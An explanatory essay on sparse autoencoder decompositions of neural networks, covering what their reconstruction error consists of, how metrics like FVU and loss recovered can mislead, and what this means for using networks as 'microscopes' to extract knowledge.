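# The unexplained part of neural network decompositions and what it means for extracting knowledge

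## Reading knowledge out of a network by taking it apart

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and for the most part nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out, usually by splitting the network's internal activity into simpler parts and studying what makes each part respond and what it does next. The splitting methods in common use leave a remainder that belongs to none of the named parts. This remainder matters to people who want to check or control a network, and in a different way to people who want to learn something from one.

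### The microscope proposal

"Microscope AI" means learning from a network's insides instead of from its answers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which grew out of long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

People train a model to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then use those findings to decide what to do. The model itself never acts. Olah complained that safety researchers had accepted too easily that somebody must build agents, meaning systems that act in the world on their own. Olah liked to illustrate the microscope approach with Google Translate, which ordinarily takes in a sentence and returns a translation. A microscope version would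 be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the translator had picked up in learning to translate well.

Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents, and he ranked them last among four ways interpretability might help with safety. He thought they might be enough for a while if the leading group of developers had a long head start. The proposal also depends on the strong assumption that people can read a large network at all. Olah pictured the result as something like decompiled software, perhaps as long as the whole Linux kernel but faithful to the network and understandable to a patient reader. He also guessed that the concepts inside networks get crisper as models approach human ability, then stay crisp but become alien beyond that point. If that guess is right, researchers are least likely to have existing words for the knowledge most worth extracting.

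Researchers have already extracted knowledge from networks on a small scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples, including a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters, and another that found previously unknown visual features of immune cells by analysing an image network.

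### What there is to take apart

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In mid-sized models this list has a few thousand entries, and we can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

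Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in rather than overwriting the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is part of the model and is different from the "residual" of a decomposition, which is what the decomposition fails to explain.

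Attention layers move information between token positions. The other main kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A neuron that fires adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires.

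### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Nearly all the methods discussed here assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature has its own direction in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it roughly as

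x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where x is the activation, each w is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength with which that feature is present.

Under this formula, features combine by addition, and a stronger feature is a longer step in the same direction. Early statements of the hypothesis also claimed that every feature is one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separated that claim from the other two after other researchers had found features that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. He regarded addition and scaling as the part that matters, and wrote that if they fail, it is "back to the drawing board".

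It is not settled how far networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this claim, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them. The weak version has plenty of support, but experiments have shown the strong one to be false for some models. A method that can only add up directions will either leave whatever a network represents differently in the unexplained remainder or approximate it clumsily with many directions.

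### Why not just read the neurons?

Researchers first tried neurons, the obvious parts of a network, but many neurons respond to things with no visible connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

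The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The information can survive this overlap, as a small example from the survey by Shi and colleagues shows. Let a single number x store two features, f and g, each either 0 or 1, by the rule x = f − g. A positive x means that f is present, and a negative x means that g is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because then x is 0 and both look absent. If each feature is independently present on one input in a hundred, both are present on one in ten thousand. Two features can therefore share one dimension with almost no loss, provided that they are sparse, that is, rarely active. Recovering them takes a nonlinear step, because a linear readout of x captures at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the two become.

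In late 2026, Cammarata challenged this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread its own standard examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames architectural flaws and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and research on language models gives it some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They also found that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers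 trained on labelled examples.

An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus any constant bias. So if neurons are good enough units of analysis, the unexplained part is the set of neurons that nobody can describe. But researchers have mostly studied the unexplained part in dictionaries of directions, which they built on the assumption that superposition is real.

### Sparse autoencoders

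Suppose that an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very long list. Then the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that learns such a list, its dictionary, from a large sample of activations. With the symbols slightly simplified from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, it works like this:

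Encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: SAE(x) = Dz + b

Error: error(x) = x − SAE(x)

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each column of the matrix D is the dictionary direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its entry in z. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so as to make

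‖x − SAE(x)‖² + S(z)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the squared length of the error, and the second enforces sparsity.

There are two common ways to enforce sparsity. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance and S is zero. The older method, which Bricken and colleagues used, takes the ReLU for σ and makes S proportional to the sum of the entries of z, which penalizes all latent activity. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

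Sparsity makes the decomposition informative, but it also causes much of the error. Without it, a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions could assign one latent to the positive direction of each axis and another to the negative, and reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing anything about the model. With it, the SAE must reconstruct each activation from a few directions, and researchers hope these are the ones the model itself uses. A small error doesn't guarantee that they are. Sharkey and colleagues point out that enlarging the dictionary can keep reducing the error, but in the limit every data point gets its own latent, and the dictionary becomes a lookup table that explains nothing. Researchers therefore use the separate word "latent" for a unit of the SAE, and have to check whether it matches a feature of the model.

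The encoder is also deliberately weaker than it could be. Slower search procedures might better identify which directions went into an activation, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these procedures would recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, dictionary and sparsity rule as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a single state. Its error is the layer's true output minus the transcoder's output. Researchers who trace a computation through several layers include these errors in their diagrams as "error nodes".

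### A lost feature in four percent of an activation

In a toy network, each activation has three entries, with one feature along each axis. The first feature represents French text, the second represents text about law, and the third represents something no researcher has noticed. On a certain token the activation is (3, 4, 1), so all three features are present, the third weakly.

A TopK SAE with k = 2 has room for two latents. Even if its dictionary contains all three directions, it keeps the 3 and the 4, drops the 1 and returns (3, 4, 0). An SAE that never learned the third direction returns exactly the same vector. Either way the error is

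(3, 4, 1) − (3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

The squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, and that of the error is 1. The SAE has therefore reproduced 25/26 of the squared length, or just over 96 percent, but it has lost the third feature entirely. Someone who reads only the latents sees French and law and can't tell that a third feature was present.

An SAE that reconstructs the activation (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0) misses the third feature. An SAE that returns (3, 3, 1) has all three features among its latents and only gets the strength of the second wrong. Both errors are about 4 percent of the activation's squared length, so the percentage doesn't distinguish the two cases. Averaging over tokens makes a missing feature even harder to detect when the feature is rare. If the third feature occurs on one token in a thousand, and every other token's activation is (3, 4, 0), dropping it adds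 an error of only about 0.004 percent of the total squared length.

Real errors are messier than (0, 0, 1). Directions overlap, and an error vector with thousands of entries can combine features the SAE missed, features whose strength it estimated incorrectly, and activity that may not correspond to any feature.

### Two kinds of dark matter

"Dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy, has become a popular name for what a decomposition misses, but it has two easily confused meanings. In the 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah used it for features so rare that dictionary learning may never find them. He had noticed that Anthropic's model Claude knew far more about San Francisco than a dictionary of 13 million features had captured. Engels and colleagues use it for an amount of error, the variance in the activations that an SAE leaves unexplained.

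An SAE could lack an enormous number of rare features and still have an excellent average score, because a feature that is active on one token in a billion adds nothing to the error on all the others. An SAE can also leave much of the variance unexplained without lacking any features, if it gets their strengths wrong. In the toy example, if the dictionary never learned the third direction, a feature is missing and there is also error. If the dictionary has the direction but the limit of two latents cut it off, there is error on this token but no missing feature.

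### What a microscope would have to show

Someone who uses a network as a microscope would value the third feature more than French or law, because nobody had a name for it. The arithmetic above gives some reason to think that a decomposition could miss it. SAE training favors directions that are strong and frequent. Knowledge that a model has only just acquired, or that few of its training examples call for, might be neither. It could then end up in the unexplained part, and the decomposition would recover mainly what people already knew. This is a conjecture about trained networks and doesn't follow from the equations. A new idea could also be strong and common in the data, or could be a new combination of features already in the dictionary.

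Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from a decomposition with large gaps in it. Sam Zimmerman retells one case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Researchers had trained an SAE on a model of protein sequences, and one of its latents responded to the Nudix box, a pattern found in certain enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in the Swiss-Prot database did not list the pattern. The researchers checked the protein's structure and a second database, and found the pattern in both. They needed only this one latent, so whatever else the SAE had failed to capture did not affect the result. The discovery was modest, since the second database already listed the pattern.

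Current decompositions are far from Olah's complete and faithful decompiled program, and the large industrial teams no longer aim directly for it. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anyone who wants to use a network as a microscope in the near future will probably have to use a partial decomposition. So it matters whether a model's new knowledge does tend to collect in the part that the decomposition leaves out, and how complete a decomposition has to be before people can extract that knowledge and rely on it.

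## How the unexplained part is measured

Researchers have to reduce the reconstruction error to a single score before they can compare decompositions. Some scores measure how large the error is, and others measure how much worse the model predicts text when it continues from the reconstruction. Nearly all are fractions with different denominators, so the same SAE can look almost complete on one score and badly incomplete on another.

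### Error as a share of variance

The most common score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation over the dataset. The numerator is the average squared length of the error. The denominator is what the numerator would be if we ignored the input and always returned x̄. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, an SAE that does only as well as x̄ has an FVU of 1, and one that does worse has an FVU above 1. Some papers, such as *Mind the Tail* (2026), call the same quantity "normalized mean squared error", and others subtract it from 1 and report "variance explained".

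Subtracting the average makes a large difference. In the toy network, an SAE that returns (3, 4, 0) every time misses a third feature that occurs on one token in a thousand. The error is only about 0.004 percent of the total squared length. But the FVU, which subtracts the average, is about 1, because the third feature is the only thing that varies and the SAE misses all of it.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either length or subtracting an average. If a token's activation is (3, 4, 1) and its reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), this ratio is 1/√26, or about 20 percent, while the ratio of squared lengths is about 4 percent.

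FVU also weights errors in all directions equally, regardless of how the model uses those directions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally many active latents but preserve different information. For example, suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A returns (0.9, 0) and (0, 1), while SAE B returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). Their squared errors are equal, but a later layer that uses only the first entry gets exact values from B and a wrong value for the first token from A.

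### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To test whether the error affects the model's predictions, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs, uses the increase in this loss as its primary measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that variance explained does not account for the error's downstream effects.

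It is hard to tell whether an increase of, say, 0.2 is large. So many papers rescale it into "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss when a constant vector replaces the activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, use zero as the constant. An SAE that always returns zero then recovers 0 percent of the loss, and a perfect SAE recovers 100 percent. Other researchers use the average activation. Shi and colleagues warn that scores computed with different constants are not comparable.

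The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that the original loss is 2.0 and the spliced loss is 2.2. If zero ablation raises the loss to 12, the SAE has recovered 98 percent. If mean ablation raises it only to 4, the same SAE has recovered 90 percent. The more the ablation raises the loss, the higher the SAE scores. The choice of site matters for the same reason. According to *Gemma Scope*, mean ablation does far more damage in the residual stream than at a single layer, so an equal increase in loss from splicing in the SAE gives a higher score there.

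Loss recovered isn't strictly a share either, because it can exceed 1. *C²R* (2026) points out that it equals 1 when the spliced model predicts as well as the original and is higher when the spliced model predicts better. Loss also depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so improvements on some tokens can cancel harm on others. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this because it compares the full set of predicted probabilities before and after splicing and is zero only when they agree.

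### Loss restated as training compute

The best-known demonstration of the baseline problem comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss when measured against zero ablation. The paper reports this figure only in a footnote, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score well.

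*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes measuring the spliced model's loss by how much pretraining compute an ordinary language model would need to reach the same loss. For the paper's SAE, this was 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, describes the performance as equivalent to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute".

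The same SAE can score 98.2 percent on one scale and 10 percent on the other because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the invented example, the full model has a loss of 2.0. A model trained with a tenth of the compute might well have a loss of 2.2, and the SAE would then score 10 percent on the second scale.

The compute figure looks worse and is probably more informative, but it doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge, because GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in and a weaker model can reach the same average loss by making different mistakes. Calculating the figure also requires loss data from comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, and few people outside the large laboratories have that data.

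Gao and colleagues found that squared error predicts the increase in loss quite well within one family of SAEs. When they fixed the number of active latents and varied only the dictionary size, the two quantities followed a clean power law. The relation changed with the type of SAE, and at the same squared error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than the alternatives did.

### No single percentage of understanding

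Shi and colleagues compare several published figures that might seem to show what fraction of a model researchers understand, and conclude that the figures measure different things. The table lists three of these figures and the two GPT-4 figures.

| Quantity | Denominator | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Variance of the activations at one layer | At least 65 percent, middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
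| Loss recovered | Damage from zero ablation | 98.2 percent, GPT-4 |
| Equivalent compute | Pretraining compute of the full model | 10 percent, GPT-4 |
| Paths in a circuit graph that avoid error nodes | All paths, weighted by strength | 61 percent, an 18-layer model |
| Prompts whose circuit graph gave satisfying insight | Prompts that the researchers tried | About a quarter, Claude 3.5 Haiku |

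No formula converts the measure in one row into the measure in another. A path through a circuit graph counts as unexplained if it passes through even one error node, so the score depends on the length of the paths as well as the size of the errors. The measure in the last row depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and they said it was hard to quantify.

The measures in the first three rows don't depend on whether anyone understands the latents. A latent that nobody can interpret contributes to variance explained and loss recovered just as much as one with an obvious meaning. To try to address this in GPT-2, Gao and colleagues automatically generated explanations of the latents as short token patterns with wildcards, predicted each latent's activity from its explanation alone, and spliced the predictions into the model. This comes closer than anything in the table to measuring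 how much of the model people can explain. The explanations accounted for more of GPT-2's performance than a table of adjacent word pairs would, which is a modest result.

### How one direction can hide the rest

Another problem affects FVU scores even when everyone agrees on the formula. Transformers often produce "massive activations", unusually large values in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions. Earlier studies connected them with attention sinks, tokens, often the first in the text, that draw attention from other positions largely regardless of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how these values affect the standard measures of SAE quality.

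The experiments covered ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times as large as the activation were trained on each model's middle-layer residual stream, over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In these layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

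An error vector has one part along PC1 and one part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the whole. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (FVU outside PC1)

An SAE that minimizes squared error learns PC1 almost perfectly, since most of the possible error lies there. Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes:

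total FVU ≈ (1 − w₁) × content FVU

"Content" is their name for everything outside PC1. They checked the approximation in nine of the models, and it held to within 0.2 percent.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case, with a w₁ of 99.888 percent. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would be useless, but a perfect SAE would explain just 0.112 percentage points more of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33.0 percent of the content unexplained. Multiplying 0.00112 by 0.330 gives a total FVU of 0.00037, so these SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance. The total FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

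Total FVU can also rank models incorrectly. It makes Qwen's SAEs look 180 times better than Gemma-2-9B's, although Qwen's leave more of the content unexplained. The next table gives the figures for the nine models. "Bypass" is a repair that Delisle and Tan propose. The last two columns give the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recur in another training run.

| Model | Variance on PC1 (%) | Total FVU (%) | Content FVU (%) | Content FVU with bypass (%) | Top 50 that recur (%) | Same, with bypass (%) |
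|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 | 24.3 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
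| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

These SAEs are small by current standards, and larger ones would do better than these content figures. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the dictionary lowered content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent. But the factor 1/(1 − w₁) depends on the activations and applies to any SAE that reconstructs PC1 well.

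### Important latents that do not recur

Someone who wants to learn from a decomposition will naturally start with the latents that most affect the model's performance. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They also trained each SAE several times from different random starting points, and counted a latent as recurring if another run contained a latent pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

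In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less reliably than latents picked at random, although we would expect them to recur most reliably. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, while about 27 of 50 random latents would have had none. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models behaved similarly, and the averages for all five models, including GPT-2, were between 43.5 and 48. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, showed the opposite pattern, and about nine in ten of their top latents recurred.

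Delisle and Tan trace the problem to the many ways of building one vector out of others. For example, if PC1 points along the first axis, the SAE can reconstruct (2, 0, 0) with one latent that points along PC1. It can also add (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), or (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), or any of infinitely many other pairs whose components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize their strength, so all of these solutions are equally good, and each training run ends up with a different one. Delisle and Tan call the latents involved "tiles" and found 38 to 106 in each model, about 1 percent of the latents in use.

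The same picture explains why tiles look important. If we delete (1, −1, 0) from its pair, the SAE returns (1, 1, 0), which has a new sideways error. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent and left PC1 intact. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. Much of a tile's apparent importance therefore comes from the fact that deleting it breaks a cancellation the SAE set up.

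A penalty on the total strength of the latents should help, because a pair of slanted latents needs more total strength than one straight latent. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. ReLU SAEs, which have this penalty built in, showed no such instability in any of the eight models tested. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the penalty increased the number of slanted latents in GPT-2 from about 65 to about 1,300 rather than replacing each pair with a single straight latent. Most of the slanted latents now recurred.

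### Removing the direction before training

In the bypass method, Delisle and Tan compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. They add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model, so the model still receives the signal it uses for attention sinks.

In the models that had the problem, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 latents then recurred, compared with 4 to 39.5 percent before. Content error fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models. The increase in loss from splicing fell by 44 percent in Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065, and by at most 11 percent in the others. Part of the gain arose because, on tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned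 with PC1, which left almost none for the content. Bypass carries one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan reduced it to 63 latents plus PC1, Qwen kept 99.4 percent of the improvement and three other models kept 68 to 80 percent.

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving all latents with noticeable PC1 alignment out of the importance ranking. This excludes at most 4 percent of the latents and makes the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass does, but does not change the reconstruction. They also tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the filtered ranking, it worked in 9 percent of cases in GPT-2, 32 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 4 percent in Qwen.

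Bypass lets PC1 through unchanged, so the direction counts as reconstructed although no latent describes it. The models need PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 component at its overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2, giving each token the average for its position in the text brought the loss back almost to normal, so PC1 there seems to carry little besides position. The same substitution in Qwen still left the loss at 4.44. Whatever else PC1 carries in Qwen remains unexplained under bypass, and content FVU doesn't count it. Bypass also leaves most of the ordinary instability in place, since only 44 to 68 percent of all latents recur with it.

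### What a report should state

Whether a published FVU has this problem depends on details that are easy to leave out. Delisle and Tan evaluated several public SAE collections and found that content FVU was typically 2 to 5 percent higher than total FVU in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twice as high in Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length, which stops a few huge activations from dominating. When they measured one of these SAEs on the original activations instead, the ratio of content FVU to total FVU rose from 1.03 to 10.9. Qwen Scope's training excluded extreme activations. For its early and middle layers, the ratio was 92 or more on all tokens and about 1.03 after dropping 0.8 percent of them.

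A report should therefore specify the layer, the excluded tokens, and whether the activations were centred or rescaled before the error was computed. Excluding the first token isn't always enough. It reduced the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent. Each layer also needs its own figure, because PC1 holds about 93 percent of the variance in the middle of Pythia-1.4B and 11 percent at the last layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* plots an average over all layers, which mixes numbers that mean different things.

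A report of total FVU should also give the largest direction's share of the variance, or FVU with that direction removed. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses variance explained as its main measure of reconstruction, and reports 99.78 percent on image-patch activations that were centred but not rescaled. This score alone does not determine how well the SAE reconstructs the variance outside the largest direction. If no direction dominates, the SAE has missed about 0.2 percent of what varies. If one direction holds 96.2 percent of the variance, as Delisle and Tan measured in the image model DINOv2, the SAE could have missed nearly 6 percent of the rest.

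To judge the effect on the model, readers need the original loss, the spliced loss and the ablated loss, along with the kind of ablation used. Loss recovered can be computed from these three losses, which can't be worked out from the percentage alone. *Mind the Tail* partly follows this approach, reporting the average number of active latents, normalized error, the angle between activation and reconstruction, KL divergence, and the drop in how often the model's top prediction is right. Every such list should include the number of active latents, since an SAE can nearly always reduce its error by using more of them.

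## What the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder consists of

FVU doesn't distinguish missing features from misjudged strengths. Engels and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two in real models, where nobody has a list of the true features. They tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map, then compared the part the map predicted with the part it missed.

### Predicting the error from the activation

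For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B, plus a constant, so that Bx came as close as possible to the error x − SAE(x). This splits the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − SAE(x)) − Bx

The SAE takes the same x as input, so whatever Bx captures was available to it in a simple form, and it still failed to reproduce it.

Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the maps on 150,000 and tested them on the other 97,000.

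R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for. For predictions of the error vector, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the SAE, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents. The paper's abstract summarizes this as "about half".

Shrinkage alone does not explain why a linear map B can predict part of the error from the activation x. Reconstructions in Gemma Scope are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, so part of the error is a small copy of x, which a linear map predicts trivially. If B predicted only this part, Bx would point in the same direction as x and their cosine similarity would be close to 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

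The R² figures need careful reading, as Shi and colleagues point out, because Engels and colleagues computed R² separately for each entry of the error vector and averaged the results. This gives equal weight to entries that vary a little and entries that vary a lot. Suppose an error has two entries, with variances of 99 and 1. If the map predicts the second perfectly and the first not at all, the average R² is 0.5, but the map accounts for only 1 percent of the error's variance. Real errors are probably less lopsided, particularly because dropping the early tokens also removes many of the massive activations, but an average R² of 0.5 still only loosely means that the map predicts half of the error.

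### Why a squared length can be predictable

Engels and colleagues also used a linear function of each activation to predict the squared length of its error, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. In one simple case, a linear function can predict a squared length perfectly.

In the toy network with features for French, law and something unnamed, suppose each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength of 3, 4 or 1 respectively. The squared length of the activation then equals the sum of its three entries weighted by 3, 4 and 1, whichever features are present. For (3, 0, 1), this gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. When strengths vary or directions overlap, a weighted sum predicts the squared length less accurately, but the prediction can still be good if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once.

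So we would expect a high R² if SAE errors consisted mostly of sparse features that the dictionary lacks, and Engels and colleagues interpret it this way. I would be cautious about inferring missing features from a high R², though. If some kinds of text are harder to reconstruct, and the activation linearly records which kind of text it is, the error's length will be predictable whatever the error is made of. Simpler predictors (the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss) all did much worse than the activation, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

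### What the split can separate

A missing feature should show up in the linear part of the error. If an SAE never learned the toy network's third direction, its error on (x₁, x₂, x₃) is (0, 0, x₃). This error is a linear function of the input, because a matrix that keeps the third entry and sets the others to zero predicts it exactly.

If a TopK SAE has all three directions but can use only two at a time, its error is (0, 0, 1) on (3, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on (1, 3, 4). The error keeps only the smallest entry of the input, and no matrix can do this for every input. Much of the error will therefore be in the nonlinear part.

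Engels and colleagues generalize the idea by writing an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a "dense" component, meaning anything that a few directions cannot capture. The error then has three sources:

error = unlearned features + dense component + introduced error

The introduced error is the difference between the learned features' true contribution to the activation and the SAE's approximation of it. Engels and colleagues propose that the linear part of the error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

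They tested the method on artificial data with known answers. They treated the output of a Gemma Scope SAE as a real activation, because the features in that output are known exactly. They then passed it through the SAE again with some latents switched off to imitate unlearned features. They added noise to the input to imitate dense structure, and noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. The cross-correlations were only 0.10 and 0.14.

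The method failed on another artificial dataset, made of sums of random directions from a set of 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space. Even without noise, the SAE's simulated output and the linear prediction together left part of the activation unexplained. This part was largest when the SAE lacked an intermediate share of the features. Engels and colleagues argue that random directions are a poor model of real activations, and cite other work with the same conclusion.

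Superposition could cause such a failure. In the earlier example, a single number x = f − g stores two rare features. An SAE that has learned f but not g returns 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is −1, so its error is −1 when g is present and 0 otherwise. If f and g are equally rare, the best linear prediction of this error from x has an R² of about one half, because a linear map cannot respond to g without also responding to f. Half of the error from an unlearned feature would then count as nonlinear. The split between linear and nonlinear error is clean only to the extent that unlearned features are orthogonal to learned ones.

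### Evidence that the two parts differ

If unlearned features leaked heavily into the nonlinear part, a wider dictionary should shrink it, as in the toy case, where an SAE that learns g has no error left. Engels and colleagues looked most closely at two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With the number of active latents held fixed, they found that the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, and nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error. In other layers it fell somewhat with width, but those layers have too few SAEs of different sizes to establish a trend.

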